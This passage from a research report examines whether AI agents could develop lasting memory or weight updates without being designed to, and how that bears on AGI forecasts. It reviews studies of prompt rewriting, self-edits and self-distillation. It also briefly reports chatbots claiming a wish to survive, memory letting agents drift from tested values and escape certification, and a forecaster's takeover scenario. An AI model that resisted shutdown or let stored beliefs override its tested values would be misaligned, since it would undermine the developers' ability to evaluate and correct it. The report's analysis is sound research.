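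Where the rule is stored also matters. If it is in a file that the agent may or may not open, it is advice, and it makes sense to count it as memory. If the system loads the file into every prompt, the rule has much the same standing as the user's own instructions, so it makes more sense to count it as self-modification.

A standing rule's effect, good or bad, also repeats in every later session. If the agent writes a rule in the first of ten linked sessions and it saves one minute in each later session, it saves nine minutes in total, while a bad rule does its damage nine times. Summed reward would therefore favour good rules more strongly than most single facts, but it would also penalise early, clumsy attempts at writing rules more heavily.

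### Rewriting the whole system prompt

*META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose instructions change after every attempt at a task. The actor, Google's Gemini-3-Flash with fixed weights, attempts a task such as a text adventure game. After each attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5 reads the record of all attempts so far and writes a new system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the actor's context. GPT-5's own prompt for web tasks includes the warning that its guidance "replaces all prior ACTOR instructions", so the actor loses any earlier instructions that GPT-5 leaves out.

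They scored a series of $K$ attempts by

$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_k}{J_{\max} \sum_{k=1}^{K} k},$$

where $J_k$ is the reward for attempt $k$ and $J_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Later attempts count for more. With six attempts, the last makes up 29% of the score and the first makes up 5%.

The researchers optimised the meta-prompt, which is the text that tells GPT-5 how to write its guidance. In each round, a model studied a series of attempts and proposed a revised meta-prompt, and the search kept the revision only if it did better on validation tasks. This took 12 to 15 rounds and cost about $30 to $70 per benchmark. The table compares an actor whose prompt never changed with actors whose prompts GPT-5 rewrote:

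| Tasks | Prompt unchanged | Rewritten, ordinary meta-prompt | Rewritten, optimised meta-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text games used in the search | 0.195 | 0.215 | 0.396 |
| New text games | 0.228 | 0.286 | 0.414 |
| Web tasks on familiar sites | 0.563 | 0.567 | 0.693 |
| Airline customer service | 0.450 | 0.633 | 0.717 |

On the familiar games and websites, rewriting the prompt hardly helped until the researchers had optimised the meta-prompt. In customer service, more than two thirds of the gain came without any optimisation. How much a capable model can do unaided therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

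The search, rather than a person, found the strategies in the optimised meta-prompts. They include instructions for GPT-5 to work out whether the actor ignored its guidance or the guidance was wrong, and to keep a successful route while testing only small changes to it. But the researchers designed the rewriting step, and one model rewrote the instructions of another. An agent that edited its own instructions would have to both act and rewrite.

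In a smaller experiment from the same work, more directly relevant to reinforcement learning, Lou and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with a 4-billion-parameter model and trained it with GRPO to write better prompts for the same actor. After 1,920 practice runs, the average score on the familiar games had risen only from 0.146 to 0.150, and the actor still did worse than with an unchanged prompt, which scored 0.195. This is one small model on three games, but as with the unhelpful early hints in Chen and colleagues' navigation task, reward would have favoured leaving the prompt alone if the model had been free to do so.

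### Training on self-written data

The nearest test of Patel's fine-tuning tool is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). It has an inner loop that updates the weights and an outer loop of reinforcement learning that improves the material for those updates. To teach the model the contents of a passage, SEAL works as follows:

1. The system shows the model the passage and asks it to list implications of what it says. This list is the self-edit.
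2. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list. To save computing power, it trains only a small set of added weights.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the reward for the list.
4. The system repeats this for five lists per passage and trains the original model to write lists like the best one.

The last step is a simple form of reinforcement learning that trains the model to imitate its successful attempts. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, but training was unstable.

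They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions that it answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time, or from 200 passages together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
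| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the bare passage barely helped, which matches what Patel's friends told him about the naive approach. Even before reinforcement learning, the model could write helpful training data when asked. Reinforcement learning added another 7.3 points for single passages and 2.8 points for 200 passages.

In a second test, a model with 1 billion parameters tried to solve visual puzzles from ARC, a benchmark for abstract reasoning. The self-edit specified how to transform the example puzzles, such as by rotating them, and training details such as the learning rate. The success rate rose from 20% before reinforcement learning to 72.5% after it, while the best settings chosen by people reached 100%. However, the test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that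 the model could solve with the right settings.

Both tests started from a model that often succeeded, and SEAL would otherwise need a great deal of computing time. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate because it requires training and testing a whole model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage come to 500 evaluations, which take about four to six hours if run one after another. If only one self-edit in 1,000 helped, as with the complete note chain in the earlier example, finding the first would take 8 to 12 hours of evaluations on average. Every passage also needs a set of questions with known answers, which ordinary work doesn't supply.

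SEAL is at most degree 2 because the researchers built the update step and ran it on every input. Reward shaped only what went into that step. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future agent could write a self-edit after an interaction to trigger an update, or decide mid-reasoning to change its weights. That would be much closer to Patel's proposal.

### The cost of a second update

When Zweiger and colleagues applied SEAL's updates one after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. SEAL's training does not penalize it, because the system tests each updated copy of the model on a single passage and then discards the copy before later updates can overwrite what it learned.

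Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, extended the training to a stream of 50 passages. For each passage, their model names up to ten of its own layers to update. The system tries out ten such choices, keeps the best and moves on to the next passage with the changed model. The reward at step $t$ is

$$r_t = u_t - \lambda f_t,$$

where $u_t$ measures how well the model learned the current passage, $f_t$ measures how much it forgot of the earlier ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. They report that this improved both learning and retention compared with ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The penalty for forgetting reaches the update that caused it, so training doesn't have to trace the damage back over many steps. But people had to build this penalty, and it requires test material from every earlier passage.

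Cheong and colleagues let their model, Qwen3-8B, write its own instructions for making training data and choose the training settings, whereas SEAL prompts its model for implications. When Qwen3-8B could also see a record of earlier attempts, its accuracy peaked at 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best instructions written by people. Its proposals soon became very similar. The record helped at first but could also speed up this loss of variety.

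These successors are also designed, because both groups of researchers decided that the model would update its weights and let reward or selection determine where or how.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues measured forgetting more closely in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026). They taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained it repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, it could answer only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after training on the twentieth. With 24 varied examples per fact, it could answer 46%.

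How well the model remembered an original fact depended on the training material for later facts. After ten further facts, the model answered 44% to 48% of questions about the original fact if the later training used varied examples, and 8% to 9% if it used repeated statements. How the researchers had taught the original fact made no clear difference. These results support Wang and colleagues' decision to penalise the later update.

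For an agent with a fine-tuning tool, these results could reverse the incentive. Suppose one update raises the success rate on later tasks by $g$ through what it teaches and lowers it by $\ell$ through what it erases. For an update after the first of $K$ tasks, the earlier formula for the value of a note then becomes

$$\Delta = (K-1)(g - \ell) - c,$$

where $c$ is now the cost of the update. If the agent's first updates are crude, $\ell$ is likely to exceed $g$, so the developers would probably need to make updates reasonably safe before reward could teach the agent to use them.

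### Can notes replace learning in the weights?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that imitation can't teach a model to learn continually. He imagines training a transformer to predict another network's moves as that network improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million training steps. Once the transformer's weights are frozen, Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep inventing better strategies as the other network would, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates using only its activations. In his view, the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up is to run it. He applies the same argument to meta-reinforcement learning, so it is also a reason to doubt that multi-session training could produce an open-ended learner with fixed weights.

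He also argues that longer contexts and scratchpads can't replace weight updates. Suppose developers remove all traces of linear algebra from a model's training data and then put a textbook on the subject in its context. The chapter on eigenvectors makes sense only to a reader who already understands matrices. A human student would spend weeks on the book, and her brain would change as she learned, so she could later understand her own notes. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, and its limited number of layers restricts how many ideas it can build on one another before it produces the next token. Byrnes thinks its notes would be as unintelligible to it as the textbook.

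One reply is that writing removes the limit on consecutive steps. Every token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can take about 80,000 steps in a row. Reinforcement learning could also reward explanations that the model can easily use. However, each written token can carry only about 16 bits forward, so the text would have to summarise the model's progress very well. Byrnes answers that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model in a single pass through its layers. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he made this argument, so the disagreement rests largely on intuition.

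The objection is stronger against AI systems that establish new sciences than against agents that remember their work. A note such as "the payment service times out on Mondays, so retry" uses only concepts that a pretrained model already has. Chen and colleagues' agents only had to record which letter stood for which direction. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, which may be enough for many jobs.

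Patel makes a related objection in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He imagines saxophone students who each try the instrument once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play this way, and he doesn't think an AI system can accumulate new skills by passing itself notes either.

The analogy fits a skill that the model lacks entirely, but a model that can already program is more like an experienced saxophonist joining a new band, who would benefit from a page about its songs and habits. Lou and colleagues' results are consistent with both views. With rewritten prompts, the actor's score rose from 0.328 to 0.790 on the game Detective but only from 0.114 to 0.150 on Zork 1. Instructions can pass on a route that worked, but they left the actor far from mastering Zork 1.

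Patel also calculates that storing everything in the context would take too much memory. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, so a million tokens take 320 gigabytes. Training stores only about 0.075 bits per token in the weights, roughly 35 million times less. He thinks this compression helps a model generalise. A notes file also saves memory, since text takes only a few bytes per token, but it preserves little of what the model worked out while reading the material.

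The problem with learning in the weights is that it needs far more data. Patel's example is Cursor's model for suggesting code edits, which learns continually from over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. One agent at one company produces much less data.

### Moving a session into the weights

On-policy self-distillation is a designed way to get more out of a single session. It uses two versions of the same model. The teacher has the context of a long session, including everything the agent found out, while the student sees only a new task. The student writes an answer, and at every token, training moves its probabilities closer to the teacher's. One version of the loss is

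$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid h, x, y_{<t})\right).$$

Here $x$ is the task, $h$ is the context from the session, $y$ is the student's answer and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. "On-policy" means the student writes the answers, so training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

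Suppose the agent discovered during a session that a company's tests fail unless it starts a database first. When the student is about to run the tests, the teacher gives a high probability to the command that starts the database, and the student gives it a low one. Training raises the student's probability at that token, so the student doesn't have to memorise the whole session, most of which is irrelevant to later work.

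Patel points out that this method needs no outside check on whether the agent succeeded and gives feedback at every token. It therefore avoids the sparse rewards that make unplanned memory hard to learn. The feedback becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, because the rest of the answer builds on that mistake. The method also can't transfer anything the teacher didn't learn in context.

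O'Neill and colleagues tested a simple version, in which the teacher's context contained one invented fact. After twenty facts, the student correctly answered 27% or 31% of questions about the earlier ones, depending on which of two forms of KL the training used. When the teacher wrote the practice answers instead, the figure was 13%. On-policy training clearly helped, but ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples reached 46%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to self-distillation, because a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the example answers for fine-tuning. The test covered only isolated facts, so it doesn't show how well the method would transfer skills from a week of work.

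Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an agent for a week and give it a thumbs up, and the base model would then distil what the agent had learned. He also suggests a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, where a model builds simulations of its work and practises in them. If either method works, agents will have lasting memory in their weights by design, and unplanned self-modification will matter less for forecasts of what AI systems can do.

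### Memory and changing values

Lasting memory could also change how an agent acts on its values, whether or not anyone planned the memory. Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that beliefs determine how we apply our values. A child who already cares about animals may become a vegetarian when she learns that meat comes from killing them. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and store that conclusion. Its aim would be the same but would apply to many more beings.

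Developers would find it hard to block only the worrying beliefs, because an agent that can store where to file a report can store a conclusion about who counts as a person in the same way. Herd also expects reflection to make an agent's values more consistent over time, which could be good or bad. His evidence from existing systems is weak. He mentions reports of chatbots with memory that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, but says he hasn't examined the reports closely.

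The practical problem is that developers test a model before it accumulates memories. In the talk abstract *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI systems assume a single base model that doesn't change. A model's notes create a similar problem even when its weights stay fixed, because a company can certify the weights and then run the model with instructions that no tester has seen.

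Herd proposes testing this now, by giving agents a simple memory in a text-based virtual environment and observing which beliefs they form. The agents wouldn't need to be very competent. Researchers could then empty the memory, as Luo and colleagues did, to see whether the agents' original behaviour returned. Erasing memories stored in the weights would be harder. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model that could no longer answer any question about a fact typically still kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a statement of that fact. Developers could restore an older copy of the weights, but they would lose everything else the model had learned since.

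## What forecasters conclude

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depend partly on how AI systems will gain the ability to learn on the job. If this ability requires a new invention, forecasters have to allow time for it, and nobody has a good way to estimate how much. If more of the existing training will produce the ability, forecasters can extrapolate from current trends and will usually arrive at an earlier date.

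Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses a dinner conversation to explain why this ability matters so much to him. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. But each lab prepares its slides differently, and every job contains many such small tasks. Patel doesn't think it would be worthwhile to build a training process for each one, whereas human workers just pick them up. He suggests defining AGI as a system that could automate 95% of knowledge work, and he doesn't expect such a system without this ability.

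Models could gain long-term learning and memory by at least three routes: context windows long enough to hold months of work, memory or weight updates that developers design, and the unplanned emergence that this report examines. Forecasters often give a date for this ability without distinguishing among these routes.

### How Patel's forecast changed

Patel subtitled a June 2025 essay "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". By October he was open to the possibility that something like it could emerge from reinforcement learning. In December he compared the problem to in-context learning, which developers were still improving years after GPT-3. He expected a company to release something called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He put AGI one or two decades away.

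He also rejected the idea that companies could take a shortcut by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers work out how to learn from experience. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

By June 2026, Patel had concluded in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that lasting learning requires updating a model's weights. He estimated that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to running models for users, and this use currently does little to improve the models. But a model can learn how particular organisations work, and which mistakes it tends to make there, only while it is being used.

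His sketch of the end of 2027 starts with an agent that reinforcement learning has made just competent enough for real work. After each successful week of work, an update lets the model handle tasks slightly further from its original training, and its skills gradually spread to work that is hard to check automatically. Models would improve mainly after release. A user's approval triggers an update that developers have designed, so the sketch relies much less on emergence than his 2025 proposal of a fine-tuning tool did.

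In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) predicts that AI systems will match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was at least most of a decade away.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that missing learning abilities limit today's models, and says that GPT-6 can't do his video editor's job. But he now thinks models can improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, because it has many measurable goals, such as predicting unseen text or quickly mastering an unfamiliar video game. He expects this to bring as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

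Cindy Wu objected that defining a measure that models can't game is most of the work. Her objection seems especially relevant to learning on the job. Researchers can test in an afternoon how well a model learns a video game, but a direct test of six months' learning in an office takes six months.

### Months of work in one context

Amodei thinks companies may not need to solve continual learning as a separate problem. In an interview with Patel in February 2026, he described in-context learning as like human learning on the job but "a little weaker and a little short term", and noted that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. He said that broad skills from pretraining and reinforcement learning, combined with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He wasn't certain, but expected this combination to achieve a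 large part of it.

He also saw a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within a year or two. One idea he mentioned was to lengthen the context, which he considers a matter of engineering.

Patel objected that programming is a special case because the codebase already serves as an external memory, and few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that this supports his view, since a model can read into its context what a new employee takes six months to learn. For video editing, he imagined a model that studies Patel's old interviews, the reactions to them and the history of edits, and asks his staff questions. He gave roughly even odds that this would work within one to three years. Success probably depends largely on how much of an editor's knowledge of Patel's taste is recorded.

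Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was spending more cautiously than competitors because even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic. This caution seems consistent with his forecast, because he told Patel that he was less sure how quickly revenue would follow the technology than how quickly the technology would arrive.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated how much experience a long context could hold. A screen recording with two images per second and 250 tokens per image uses 500 tokens per second. For text alone, Epoch AI supposes that an office worker reads about 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, which it rounds up to 100,000. These assumptions give:

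| Context window | Screen recording | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days, day and night | 274 years |

A year of work would fit in about 36 million tokens if text alone is enough, but it would take billions if the model has to process images of the screen. The two assumptions therefore lead to very different forecasts.

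Epoch AI reports that context windows had been growing thirtyfold a year. At that rate, going from 1 million tokens to 10 billion would take less than three years. Patel's rough figures, 2,000 tokens in 2020 and 128,000 in 2023, imply growth of only about fourfold a year, and the same increase would then take between six and seven years. Even that rate may be too high, since in January 2026 Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* put several companies' windows at 1 to 2 million tokens, no longer than that of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro.

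Epoch AI also describes several bottlenecks:

- Models can become incoherent long before their context is full. In a simulated vending-machine business, some went off course and lost large sums.
- Cost matters too. Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was expensive to run.
- Longer tasks slow research down, because researchers have to wait for one experiment before they can design the next. Epoch AI quotes the AI researcher Noam Brown, who considers this the strongest case for long timelines.

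Longer contexts could still help reinforcement learning by letting a model work on longer tasks and check longer answers. Epoch AI therefore doesn't think these obstacles are insurmountable.

### Memory that developers build

In early 2026, some forecasters expected good notes to be enough for most jobs. They pictured an agent that keeps a short list of lasting notes in its context and detailed documents on disk. Developers would train it to write both by rewarding success in later sessions that use them and penalizing length. General ability would improve through new models every few months, each inheriting its predecessor's notes. If half of a million-token window is free for notes and the agent adds 5,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 100 days, after which a better model might compress the notes.

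It is hard for the agent to judge what information a fresh session will lack, and Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 did this poorly. Results from Cursor and from Jiang and colleagues suggest that training can probably improve this judgment. Byrnes's objection that notes can't replace learning in the weights applies less to a company's habits than to entirely new skills.

Others expect that models will soon update their weights during use. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a January 2026 essay, bases this forecast on two designs from Google researchers. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its own weights during use, mainly when the input is surprising. Hope extends the idea to blocks that update at different speeds, so fast blocks can absorb new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge.

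In one experiment, the researchers put such blocks into a Llama 3 model and gave it material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost the first language when it was given the second. With blocks at three different speeds, it did almost as well as when it had learned only one language.

The essay suggests that weight updates could speed up progress as reinforcement learning did. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled about every seven months over six years, but from 2024 it doubled every four to five months. Many people credit reinforcement learning with the faster pace. The comparison is only an analogy, and the evidence for Titans and Hope comes from small models, with at most 760 million parameters for Titans and 1.3 billion for the full Hope design.

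Per-user updates would also be expensive, because a company could no longer serve many users together with one set of weights. The essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates that many customers share, or custom models for large firms.

Specialists quoted in Transformer disagree about how close the field is to solving continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, said that Google's designs probably just make a model forget a little less. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher on those designs, doubted that his results were enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers from a solution. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

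Sutton thinks AI systems that stop learning have the wrong design. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, online by August 2026, he says that "all learning is continual" and that people needed the phrase "continual learning" only once they had built systems that stop learning. He doesn't count a chatbot's stored memories as continued learning, because its weights never change.

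Sutton's reason is the big world hypothesis, which he developed with Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any single agent, because it contains many other minds. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in. Sutton also rejects training on artificial data, because any world a program generates will be simpler than the real one.

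Like the earlier argument from Silver and colleagues, the hypothesis supports premise 3's claim that an incentive exists. However, Sutton wouldn't count an agent as learning if it responds to that incentive by keeping notes.

### What this leaves for emergence

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI comes close to predicting emergence. Transformer quotes him as saying that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". That could mean agents that develop their own memory, or just better use of longer contexts.

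A commenter on the *Overhang* essay expects reinforcement learning to produce continual learning eventually if high rewards require it. However, the commenter considers this very costly and says the field lacks open-ended environments whose rewards models can't game. The commenter also blames the data, because books and PDFs rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and learning from it.

Models that learn on the job by other means wouldn't confirm the emergence argument. Suppose a company releases a model that can do an office job for a year with all its experience in one context. Forecasters should then expect learning on the job sooner, but they would have no new evidence about whether agents invent memory when the system clears their context. A product that updates its weights after each week of work would likewise show that the developers' update method works, not that memory can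 emerge unplanned.

Longer context windows would also weaken the incentive to keep notes. If a project produces 40 million tokens, an agent with a 1-million-token window has to clear it about 39 times, and a note can help after each clearing. With a 10-million-token window, the agent clears it only three times. With a 40-million-token window, it never has to, so writing a note would take effort, $c$, without any benefit.

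Built-in memory weakens the incentive to write notes by helping agents that write none. In the earlier example based on Chen and colleagues' results, a note was worth 0.88. If built-in memory raised success without a note from 45% to 73%, and success with a note stayed at 76%, the note would be worth only $3 \times (0.76 - 0.73) - 0.05 = 0.04$.

Long contexts take a lot of compute to process, so an agent whose reward falls as it uses more compute might still have some incentive to keep short notes. But developers who already have a memory system that works will have less reason to run the multi-session training in which another kind of memory could emerge.

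How much emergence matters for timelines therefore depends on what a forecaster thinks of the alternatives. Let $p_L$, $p_D$ and $p_E$ be the chances that long contexts, designed memory and emergence, respectively, produce learning on the job by some date. If they are independent, which is a simplification, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p_L)(1-p_D)(1-p_E).$$

The emergence argument should matter most to people who doubt both long contexts and designed memory. If a forecaster gives each of those a 10% chance, increasing $p_E$ from 0 to 30% raises $P$ from 19% to 43%. If the forecaster gives each a 60% chance, the same increase raises $P$ only from 84% to 89%.

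### Forecasts from October and November 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, moved his estimate for AGI to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. In December 2025 he had said AGI was five to ten years away, and in April 2026 he still listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems. Tom's Guide attributes his confidence partly to progress with autonomous agents.

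On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. In The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel cites METR's findings as evidence that AI is already greatly speeding up AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes how many forecasters reconsidered their predicted dates in response. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI systems within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superintelligence that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also warned that some people were overreacting, and thought much of the evidence had been available for months.

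Forecasters still disagree widely. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts the chance at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI systems to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by 2027.

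Automated research is much more prominent in these updates than memory. It could speed up work on long contexts, designed memory and multi-session training, so a forecaster who predicts an earlier date for AGI doesn't necessarily expect memory to emerge unplanned.

### Observations that should change a forecast

Training is most informative when agents can use a channel, would benefit from it and are rewarded for results in later sessions. Before training, developers can check the benefit by giving an agent good notes and measuring how much its success rate improves.

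| Observation | Effect on the emergence argument | Effect on dates for learning on the job |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted notes become more common and more useful during training on task reward alone | Strong support | Earlier |
| Agents still write no useful notes after long training, though the channel, benefit and credit are all present | Strong evidence against | Later, unless another route is working |
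| Agents take notes before reinforcement learning, and training doesn't make the notes more common or more useful | Weak evidence against, since imitation explains them | Little change |
| A model makes good use of a context that holds months of work | No direct evidence | Much earlier |
| A product updates its weights from each user's work without losing old skills | No direct evidence | Much earlier |
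| Agents are no better after six months in a job than after one week | Weak evidence against | Later |

A negative result from a short experiment should count for less than one from a long experiment, because Qu's Gemma model learned to combine two operations from successes that were extremely rare at first.

Suppose a forecaster gives the emergence argument a 40% chance of being right. She thinks a careful experiment would show notes increasing with a probability of 60% if it is right and 15% if it is wrong. A positive result should then raise her estimate to

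$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.15} \approx 73\%,$$

and a negative one should lower it to about 24%. The launch of a successful product with designed memory is different, because companies are working on one whether or not memory can emerge. If she gives such a launch a probability of 90% in the first case and 85% in the second, it should raise her estimate only to about 41%, even if it brings her date for AGI forward by years.
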